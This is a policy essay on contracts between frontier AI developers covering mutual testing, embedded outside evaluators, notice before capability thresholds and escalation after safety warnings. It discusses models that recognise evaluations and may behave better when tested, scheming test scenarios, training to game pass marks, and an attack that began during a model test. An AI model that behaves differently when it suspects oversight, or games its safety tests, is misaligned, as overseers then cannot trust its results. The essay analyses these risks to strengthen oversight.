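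A dishonest developer could most easily abuse the term that specifies the model version, by submitting a well-behaved version and releasing another. Each developer could deposit a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as it would for its logs. Somebody would still have to check that the computers running the test had loaded those weights, which an outside tester working inside the company could do but a rival using the public interface could not.

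The contract should also name the harness the test will use. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, pointed out that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A test of the model alone might therefore miss what customers could do with it.

Turning safeguards off for testing is standard practice. OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed some of their external safeguards in 2025, because a filter that blocks a request prevents the tester from learning how the model would have answered it. However, testing without filters makes the product look more dangerous in the published results than it is, which is a good reason to repeat part of the test with the filters on.

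A test can also cause the kind of accident it is meant to prevent, as several did in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* sets conditions for outside partners that run cybersecurity tests. By default, tests must run in a sandbox with no internet access, and the partner must verify this before each one. A pact could copy these conditions almost unchanged, and a dated record of each check would be easy to present as evidence in a dispute.

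Evaluators need time because the tests are large. OpenAI's scheming scenarios alone required 1,300 runs per model, and researchers then had to read the interesting ones. A developer in a hurry could comply with a duty to allow testing by granting access on the Friday before a Monday launch. The contract could prevent this by counting the 20 days from when access begins, so that granting access late would delay the release rather than shorten the test.

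### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. This was part of a wider proposal for slowing AI development, but Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

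The company has done some of what it promised. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started receiving this access. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and it has held early discussions with Hugging Face. It aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

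Anthropic's rivals have been slower to bring in outside evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both supported Amodei's idea, but as of 19 October OpenAI had announced no plan to bring them in, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. However, OpenAI had let METR read thousands of logs during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

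The publication terms are the most useful part for anyone drafting a pact. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. However, Anthropic decides what falls within the categories, and in a contract between rivals that decision should go to someone else.

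Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor has legal authority, while METR has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke.

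The charge about ties is fair, but METR's published judgements don't suggest that it has been captured. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that the risk from automated research was very low, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed one of the company's own early warning thresholds.

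The charge about authority is harder to answer, but a pact between developers could help. Anthropic's promise to METR is voluntary, so Anthropic can withdraw it. If Anthropic made the same promise to Google and OpenAI in a contract, ending METR's access without good reason would be a breach, and both companies have the legal resources to contest it.

Rival developers have also tried using a single outside tester. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment during the same month. It examined the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against them. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The companies took part voluntarily, and none is required to do so again.

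### What a test can prove

If OpenAI complained that Anthropic had broken a testing agreement, an arbitrator could settle most of the likely disputes from records of when access began, how many runs the tester made, which filters were off and whether the final report arrived. The tester logs what it sends and the developer's servers log what they receive, so neither side could easily falsify the record. Compliance with a duty to allow testing is therefore easy to verify, except that checking which model answered takes someone inside the company.

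It is much harder to prove that the model is safe. Even a perfect score leaves room for doubt, just as an auditor's sample can miss a hidden near miss. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* each time it meets a certain situation, the chance that it behaves well in all of *n* runs is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If a model never misbehaves in *n* test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI ran each scheming scenario 100 times, so a model that never schemed in a given scenario could still scheme in it about 3 per cent of the time. If the model met that situation 10,000 times a day after release, it could misbehave about 300 times a day. More runs would help only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use.

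Models increasingly notice when they might be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This doesn't show that the suspicion made the model behave better. But OpenAI says that this awareness has already influenced the results of such tests, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes.

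The effect could be large. If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96 per cent of runs, only about 40 of 1,000 clean runs would show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The highest rate of misbehaviour that the test can't rule out would rise from 0.3 per cent to about 7 per cent.

That is a pessimistic case, because a model that suspects a test nearly everywhere may behave as well in ordinary work as it does in tests. The gap between its rates of suspicion in tests and in real use therefore matters more than the 96 per cent itself. A contract could require the developer to measure how often the model mentions during real use that it might be in a test, and to give the tester that figure. This measurement would still miss suspicions the model doesn't state.

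Experts who review a developer's own evidence face similar problems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, though it didn't veto or redact anything.

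An arbitrator would find it very hard to base a ruling on that verdict, because Anthropic's conclusion may well be correct but its evidence doesn't establish that conclusion, and the reviewers' own view is a best guess. If Anthropic had promised its rivals a safe model, both sides could cite the review in their favor. A promise to give METR the full report by a certain date and let METR publish its opinion would leave little to dispute.

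Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This is a strong objection to certificates of safety but a weaker one to a duty to allow testing, because better methods will probably come from people who have had access to the models.

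If the developers agreed on a pass mark instead, such as a scheming rate below 1 per cent on a named set of tests, it would be more useful as a trigger for further testing than as proof that a model is safe. An arbitrator could easily enforce a pass mark, but a developer could train its model to meet it, and Cotra notes that it is already hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests.

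### What testing gives away

Testing between rivals leaks information in both directions. The tester learns how the other company's model behaves and may see its reasoning, which is valuable for training a competing model. The tested company learns the tester's methods, because every question arrives on its own servers. OpenAI's scheming scenarios took work to design, and once Anthropic has seen them, it could train Claude on them, deliberately or by accident. A contract should forbid both sides from training on anything from the tests. This ban would be hard to enforce, so testers should also hold back some questions for the next round.

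Joint evaluation does little competitive harm when a model has already been released, since rivals can buy access and study it as much as they like. The harm is much greater for unreleased models. After a few days of testing a competitor's next model, OpenAI would know how far behind it was and what to build in response, and its researchers would still know this even if the pact limited how they could use it. Twenty business days of testing could also delay a launch by a month, which would help competitors outside the pact.

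An outside tester can reduce leaks, but developers may still worry about them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used a great deal of private data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions were described as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Those developers, the readers Anthropic worried about most, are the ones who would receive the results under a pact. They would probably have to accept METR's verdict without seeing the reasons for it.

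A tester that holds several companies' secrets is also an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models from it in March. It also disclosed that attackers had probed its systems in May and had tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an address it had left exposed. METR believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, and it treated both events as near misses. Developers that rely on one tester should pay for its security, or at least inspect that security.

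Government testers already see models before release. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that American and British officials had received access at various stages of development. Developers evidently tolerate outside testers at that stage if the testers don't sell a competing product. Using a single outside tester puts a developer at a moderate competitive disadvantage.

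Joint evaluation also creates a risk of selective publication. A rival could run fifty tests and publish only the five that embarrass its competitor, while the developer of the tested model could publish only the favorable results. Companies that test each other might also go easy, because a company that publishes damaging results can expect the other to respond in kind. The remedy is to deposit a list of the planned tests with the neutral intermediary before anyone runs them. A company that publishes one result must then publish the rest, or at least say how many it left out.

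A developer can also mislead with a statement that is narrowly true. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic hadn't lied, but the public wouldn't have known what was missing without an outsider who had read both versions.

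For this reason the tester should assess the redactions as well as the model. METR had already done this in March, when its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered both Anthropic's argument and what Anthropic planned to leave out of the public version.

### How reactor owners inspect each other

The best-known example of companies inspecting one another comes from nuclear power. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran America's reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they expected the public and the government to hold all of them responsible for the next accident. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

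About every two years, an INPO team visits each plant, watches the staff work and reads the maintenance records. Some of the inspectors are on loan from other reactor owners. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public but has shown them to its members. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes an annual meeting where INPO's president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had scored, by name. Executives with poor ratings saw them shown to the few dozen people whose opinion probably mattered most to them.

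Poor ratings brought financial pressure as well as embarrassment. The owners' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A bad inspection can therefore cost a company money every year, without anyone having to prove a breach in court.

Peer pressure still had limits. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been asleep on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management was to blame, and the chairman and the president left the following year. INPO's criticism had much more effect after the regulator closed the plant.

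Reactor owners also had much less to fear from each other than AI developers do. Most were regional monopolies whose prices were set by the state, so a company in Illinois could lend its best engineer to a plant in Pennsylvania without losing a customer. They bought their reactors from a handful of manufacturers and had few technical secrets. Federal law also gave them a direct stake in each other's safety, since every owner must contribute if the cost of an accident anywhere in the country exceeds the damaged plant's own insurance. INPO began when owners competed very little, and it has survived the partial opening of electricity markets since the 1990s, which suggests that inspection can withstand some competition once it is well established.

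Oil companies are a closer match to AI developers because they compete and guard their methods. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010, a presidential commission urged the industry to set up a safety institute modelled on INPO, but recognized that rivalry and trade secrets would make this harder. The industry founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. Its members have outside auditors check how they manage safety, rather than having competitors inspect and grade them.

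The precedent for joint evaluation is therefore of medium strength. Electricity companies have sustained peer inspection for more than four decades, but they were barely rivals and had a strong regulator behind them. This suggests that an outside tester would suit AI developers better than inspectors from competing companies. The developers could still copy the chief executives' meeting, with the tester privately showing the heads of all the member companies how each company had done. That would cost little and reveal few technical details, though AI executives who already criticize each other in public may be harder to embarrass than the heads of electricity companies.

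## Notice before a model crosses a capability threshold

Joint evaluation can show what a model can do only after it is built, which may be just a few weeks before release. A duty to give notice before a model crosses a capability threshold would warn rivals earlier, so they could fix software the new model might attack and prepare safeguards for when their own models become as capable.

The central difficulty is that nobody decides when a model crosses a capability threshold. A developer chooses when to start training a model and when to release it, but it has to test the model to find out what it can do. Once tests show that the model has crossed the threshold, it is too late to give advance notice. Before then, the developer can only offer a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, an arbitrator would struggle to tell whether the developer made an honest mistake or lied.

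The contract could therefore require developers to file forecasts on fixed dates, without requiring the forecasts to be right. A missed filing would be easy to prove, but a dishonest forecast would take much longer to expose. If a developer forecasts a 10 per cent chance of crossing a threshold in the next three months and then crosses one, that proves very little, because things with a 10 per cent chance happen fairly often. If the same thing happened three quarters running, the odds would be one in a thousand, assuming the forecasts were accurate and the events independent. But a developer may cross only one or two thresholds a year, so it could mislead its rivals for a long time before the pattern became clear.

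### How the developers' thresholds differ

The members would also have to agree on the thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum has named its "capabilities of concern" but has not said publicly how capable a model must be to meet the threshold for each. The developers' own safety policies are more specific. The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

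| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | *High:* removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. *Critical:* finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack, without human help | No threshold | A critical level, with no earlier level |
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | *High:* helps a novice make a known weapon. *Critical:* helps an expert make a highly dangerous new one, or does the whole job itself | Helps people with basic training make known weapons; replaces the rare experts needed for new ones | A critical level and an earlier "tracked" level, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons |
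| **Automated AI research** | *High:* as useful to each researcher as a mid-career engineer. *Critical:* outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast for several months | Could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubles the pace of progress | Critical levels and an earlier tracked level |

The definitions are closest for biology, where OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish between helping a novice make a known weapon and helping experts make a new one. They are furthest apart for cyberattacks. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for its hacking ability. If Anthropic had trained the same model, hacking ability alone would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Under a contract that required notice whenever a model crossed a threshold in its developer's own policy,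 OpenAI would have had to give notice because of the model's hacking ability, but Anthropic would not.

Google's September 2025 framework defined the critical level for cyberattacks by how much additional harm attackers could be expected to do with the model's help. That is a sensible measure of danger, but to apply it, an arbitrator would have to estimate the harm from attacks that hadn't happened.

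The two published speeds for automated research are also far apart. OpenAI gives the example of developing a new generation of models in four weeks, a fifth of the usual time, which implies that a generation usually takes about twenty weeks. A developer that cut this to ten weeks by automating its research would have doubled its pace, which would probably meet Anthropic's definition but fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold speed-up.

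*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late, because about three years of progress could accumulate before it applied. The arithmetic is roughly right, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce almost three years of progress. OpenAI's other test, a research agent better than any human, is supposed to give an earlier signal. But the post's complaint about vagueness applies to both tests, because an arbitrator would have no agreed way to decide what counts as a generation, how long "several months" lasts or whether an agent is superhuman.

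The policies also apply at different times. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. While the model stays inside the company, the policy requires security for its weights but no other safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed. This deadline is firm but comes after the company has started using the model.

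A contract should therefore contain its own definitions rather than refer to the companies' policies. Otherwise, a company could narrow its duty to its rivals by editing a document on its own website. The policies also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google published its latest version in April without a press release, though it had issued one for every earlier version, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

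### When outsiders learned about Astra

OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had concluded the night before, after several days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later, along with a *Safety overview* (2026).

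OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its suspicion within a day. The warning came 27 days before the release and 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the rating. But it came after the tests, so it gave advance notice of the release, but not of the threshold crossing. It was also one day short of the 20 business days that a rival or outside tester would need to examine an unreleased model.

The case also shows why a contract should require notice when a developer cannot rule out that a model crosses a threshold. If notice had been due only on confirmation, rivals would have had two days' warning. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules, describes the company's existing practice of treating a model as crossing a threshold when it cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence.

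Even this rule needs a definite starting point. The August announcement dates OpenAI's conclusion to the evening of 6 August, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) dates it to 7 August. The difference hardly matters here, but it would matter in a dispute about a 24-hour deadline. The contract could measure the deadline from when the developer's safety committee records its decision, and require the committee to meet within a few days of receiving the test results.

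It is harder to say whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes experts having the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas of their own. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. It gained control of the operating system within 12 hours. But the outside testing firm Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of the firm's test suites.

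These results may be compatible, because the targets were different. But OpenAI's definition requires success against "many" hardened systems, and a company that wanted to avoid giving notice could have argued that a browser and an operating system were not many. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. A duty that depends on the developer's own rating would therefore fall more heavily on cautious companies, and a rival would find it very hard to prove that a less cautious company had broken the duty.

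Later evidence supports OpenAI's judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. The institute thought the result supported the Critical rating for both models, but the result came almost three months after Astra's release.

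The duty also gives rivals no notice of improvements beyond the highest threshold. Critical is the top level on OpenAI's scale, so a model better at hacking than GPT-6.2 Astra would have no further threshold to cross. Rivals would get one notice, in August 2026, and none for any later model, however much more dangerous it was. A contract could fix this by also requiring notice when a model scores a stated amount higher on an agreed test than the last model for which the developer gave notice.

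### Four possible triggers

A contract could tie notice to the amount of computing used in training, a test score, a forecast date or the start of internal use, rather than to the developer's own rating. The table rates each trigger and estimates when it would have required notice about Astra.

| Trigger | How provable | How relevant to danger | When notice about Astra would have been due |
|---|---|---|---|
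| **Training compute** | Medium: records are with the developer or its cloud provider | Low | Probably before training began |
| **Score on an agreed test** | High if an outsider runs the test | Medium | When the tester first ran it, so early August or sooner |
| **Forecast date** | High for filing, low for honesty | High | At a scheduled filing before August, if OpenAI saw the result coming |
| **Start of internal use** | Medium: access logs are with the developer | High | By 7 August at the latest |

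Training compute is the easiest measure to know in advance, and the European Union bases a legal duty on it. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", or after the company learns that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects companies to estimate this total before the main training run starts.

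A company can make that estimate from its plan, before it switches on any chips, because it has to reserve them. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed, do 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total and would reach the threshold in about 29 days.

The European rule is the closest thing in current law to notice before a capability threshold, but its threshold measures training compute rather than capability. The Act treats compute as only a rough guide, since a company can try to persuade the Commission that a model is safe despite exceeding the threshold. Every new frontier model is likely to exceed 10^25 operations, so rivals who received the same notice would learn that a competitor was training another large model, which they would have assumed anyway, but nothing about the model's capabilities in hacking or biology.

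A test score is much more informative. OpenAI already sets provisional pass marks for some of its biology tests, with advice from outside experts. In one test, which involves predicting how coronaviruses enter cells, the mark is 0.75 and Astra scored 0.42. A contract could require notice at 0.6, for example, to give rivals some warning before a model reached the mark. Google's "alert thresholds" are similar. They are meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. Google can move an alert threshold if it judges the model is still far from the critical level, so a contract would have to fix the number.

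Capability can also jump past an early warning mark from one model to the next. On an OpenAI test of breaking out of restricted software, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one of 22 targets and Astra on ten. A warning mark set at five targets would have given no notice before Astra passed it. Testing unfinished versions during training would help, and developers could run a test each time training used another fixed amount of compute.

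Tests also go out of date and sometimes reveal their answers. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests because they had become too easy. Astra scored 100 per cent on another, ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws before. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI also found that a label in one biology test revealed the number of right answers. A contract would need an outside body that could replace a bad test without renegotiating the whole contract.

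The critic of OpenAI's self-improvement threshold proposes halting based on a measure from METR, the nonprofit tester. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time, and the halt would apply when that estimate reached two months. This trigger is clearer than OpenAI's definition and would also work for notice. But testers would have to build tasks that take a person two months and find people to do them, so the estimate would probably be least reliable near the contract's threshold.

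Rivals most want to know when a developer expects its model to cross a threshold. The EU's Code of Practice already calls on its signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a set of probabilities. METR's (2025) template for a safety framework has a section for these estimates. The public summary of OpenAI's European framework describes three tiers for cyberattacks but gives no dates for reaching them. The fuller version that the Code requires for the EU's AI Office may contain dates, but competitors can't see it.

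A developer decides when to start using a model internally, so it can announce this in advance without forecasting anything. A notice duty tied to internal use also covers models that are never released to the public. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face attack, so a duty tied to release would never have applied to it.

The contract would have to define internal use broadly, because the Hugging Face attack began during a test, not while staff were using the model for ordinary work. A workable definition could follow OpenAI's own monitoring rule. Since August, OpenAI has monitored every use of Astra with tools, such as the ability to run code, including in training and evaluation. Notice could be due five business days before a developer first gives such tools to a model that it expects to be more capable than any it has already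 reported. An auditor could check when this happened but would need to see the developer's access logs.

No single trigger is good enough, but the triggers work fairly well together. Compute could set the dates for testing, and a high score or the start of internal use, whichever came first, could then require notice. The quarterly forecasts would provide earlier but less reliable warning.

### Whether notice would speed up the race

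Notice might speed up the race it is meant to slow, because competitors learn from it what is possible and roughly when somebody will have it. If a laboratory learns that a rival's new model can break into well-protected systems by itself, it knows that current methods can produce such a model. It can then move researchers and chips from less certain projects to building one, or release its own model early to avoid being second.

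OpenAI's announcements show how much a careful warning can reveal. On 7 August its rivals learned that it had an upcoming model with large advances in coding and hacking. On 18 August they learned that its largest planned training run of one kind was on hold, and on 1 September that the run had restarted four days earlier. A less careful competitor would have known it had a few weeks to catch up. OpenAI published this voluntarily, perhaps partly because news of an alarmingly capable model also attracts customers and investors. That is a reason to keep notices confidential, since developers might otherwise issue them as advertisements.

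*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines the worry with a mathematical model in which teams race to build a very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The researchers were surprised to find that disaster becomes more likely as the teams learn more about each other's abilities and their own.

The simplest case has two teams that know exactly where they stand. Let *Δ* be the leader's advantage in ability and *s* its level of precaution, from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI causes no disaster. Let *e* measure how much each team minds losing, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). The follower can overtake only by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *Δ*, and that is then the value of winning to it. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It will hold back only if:

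(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *Δ*, which means *s* ≤ *Δ*/*e*

The leader can therefore take precautions of at most *Δ*/*e* if it wants to be sure of winning. If *e* is 0.5, a leader with a lead of 0.5 can be completely safe, but one with a lead of 0.1 can take precautions of only 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. The danger in this model is greatest when two teams are told that they are neck and neck.

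The model doesn't quite fit frontier developers, which release new AI systems every few months and keep most of their business when they lose a round. The teams in the model also can't agree on precautions, whereas members of a pact could. The model's result is a good reason not to circulate detailed rankings of who is ahead, but a weaker reason to avoid giving any notice at all.

Developers can also race because they don't know what their competitors are doing. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow its recommendations for the industry regardless of what others do, because the developers with the weakest protections might then set the pace of development. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that its competitors are acting similarly, and it expects to often lack the information to tell. Notice from competitors would supply some of that information.

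### Ways to reveal less

A developer could give notice only to a neutral intermediary, which would record the date and keep the contents sealed until the model's release. Rivals could then check whether the developer had filed on time, but they would learn almost nothing useful before the release. They also couldn't prepare for the model, so the intermediary would need permission to warn other companies when a model threatened their systems, and staff who could recognize such threats.

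Delaying the notice to rivals has a milder form of the same weakness. If the intermediary had held OpenAI's warning for two weeks, rivals would have received it on 21 August, 13 days before Astra's release. That is enough time to alert a security team but not to find and repair many flaws. The delay would make it harder for a competitor to rush out a release but would do little to conceal what was possible, because a rival needs months to train a comparable model.

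Using coarse categories would hide more. For example, the notice could state that a member expects to reach the highest cyber threshold within six months, without naming the company or describing the model. This would protect the company's methods and launch date, although members of a small group would probably guess which company it was. The notice would still reveal that a company thinks the threshold is within reach, which may be the most valuable information in it. By late 2026, after two Critical models from OpenAI, it was no longer a secret that the threshold for cyberattacks was within reach. The same information about biology or automated research could still be very valuable.

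Simultaneous exchange addresses unfairness rather than secrecy. Every member would file its forecast on the same day each quarter, and the intermediary would open them together, so no company would reveal its plans without learning the others'. A member that didn't file would receive nothing. But exchanging named forecasts would produce a ranking of the companies that, according to the race model, would be dangerous. The intermediary could instead report only totals, for example that two members expect to cross a threshold within six months and three more within a year.

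Quarterly totals look like the best starting point. Security teams could use them to estimate roughly how long they have, and the totals would not reveal any company's position unless the group were very small. A developer could send the intermediary a named notice when it crossed a test threshold or began internal use, and the intermediary could pass on what others needed to protect themselves. The competitive harm from giving rivals full, named notice is high. This arrangement would probably reduce it to medium, though developers outside the pact would still have the advantage of revealing nothing. Any exchange of plans between competitors must also comply with competition law.

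Some of these ideas appeared in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024), which proposed that developers report safety-critical information about their systems to government, other companies and civil society, and tailor what they disclose to each recipient. The proposal covered much more than thresholds, but it was an early attempt to let developers learn about each other's risks without revealing their own secrets.

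Most later measures involve reporting to governments. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any very large training runs they planned for the next six months. This would have given the government advance notice, but President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule. California now requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. No public arrangement yet obliges a developer to warn its rivals in advance.

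### Missile launches and the thin industrial record

Industrial precedent for this duty is weak, as no industry appears to have maintained a duty for competitors to warn each other that a product is about to become dangerous. The nearest example may be the American chemical industry, where manufacturers must notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before they start making a new chemical. The agency then publishes a notice, which can use a generic name if the chemical's identity is a trade secret. The generic names support the use of coarse categories, but the law requires manufacturers to notify a regulator, and they report a decision rather than a forecast.

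The United States and the Soviet Union set a better precedent, though they were much more hostile to each other than any AI companies are. In May 1988 they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile from land or from a submarine. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. It remains valid for four days, so a short delay doesn't require a new one. The messages go through dedicated centres that the two countries had agreed in 1987 to set up in their capitals.

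The agreement has been durable. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, but said it would keep sending launch notices. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005. Both countries in each pair want to avoid mistaking a test for an attack, and giving notice has little downside because it doesn't reveal how the missile works.

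AI developers could copy the fixed format, the short period of validity and the permanent contact points. They should also make sure that notices reach the people who would act on them. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a scientific rocket, but the message never reached the Russian radar crews, who took the rocket for a possible missile. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin.

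The launch agreement is a much weaker precedent for notice before a model reaches a level of ability than for notice before internal use begins, because a government decides when to launch a missile, whereas a developer discovers what its model can do. Each government can also detect the other's launches by satellite, so it would know at once about a launch without notice. AI developers have no similar way to detect what other developers do. If a company trains a model on rented computers, their owner has some record of the run, but Google owns its computers, and nobody outside the company would see it start using a new model.

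## Escalation procedures after a warning

Norway notified Russia of a rocket launch in 1995, but the notice didn't reach the radar crews. A safety warning between AI developers could fail similarly. An engineer who emails a contact at a rival company about a dangerous flaw may reach someone who can't delay a release or who assumes a competitor is exaggerating. A fixed escalation procedure makes such a warning harder to ignore, though it can't ensure that anyone takes it seriously.

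The Frontier Model Forum thinks organizations with tested escalation procedures respond better than those that improvise under pressure, but it is referring to procedures inside each company. No frontier developers appear to have published a procedure for escalation between rivals, so the deadlines below are a proposal.

| Step | Deadline | What a contract can enforce | What depends on good faith |
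|---|---|---|---|
| **Acknowledgement by a named safety officer** | 24 hours after the warning | A reply from the officer or a named deputy | Reading the warning carefully |
| **Technical call** | 3 business days after the warning | Attendance by engineers who work on the model | Answering questions frankly |
| **Written reply** | 5 business days after the warning | A decision, the reasons for it and a list of the tests behind it | Choosing tests that could prove the warning right |
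| **Independent expert panel** | Referral within 2 business days of the reply; opinion 5 business days later | Access to the model and to listed records | Volunteering evidence the panel didn't ask for |
| **Meeting of chief executives** | 2 business days after the panel upholds a warning | Attendance and signed minutes | Willingness to change plans |
| **Notice to government** | 24 hours after the panel upholds a warning | Sending the notice | Candour about what remains uncertain |
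| **Temporary hold** | Starts when the panel upholds a warning and lasts up to 14 days | Keeping the model off the market | Using the time to fix the problem |

If warnings go through the neutral intermediary, its records can prove nearly everything in the third column, so these steps are easy to verify. The fourth column matters more to safety, because a developer could attend every meeting and answer every letter on time without changing anything.

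Requiring written reasons puts some pressure on a company that dismisses a warning. If the danger later proves real, the company's board, regulators and anyone it injured will want to know why, and an executive who has to sign the explanation will probably read it first. But lawyers will want the explanation to be short, so the contract should list the questions it must answer.

The Forum warns that tight deadlines can produce premature and unreliable reports. A company should therefore be allowed to reply in writing that it doesn't know yet, as long as it names the remaining tests and gives a date for the results. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to reporting obligations. That is a good reason to start the duty to notify the government when the panel upholds a warning, rather than when a rival sends one. If there is an attack in progress or a danger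 to life, the notice should go out at once, without waiting for the panel.

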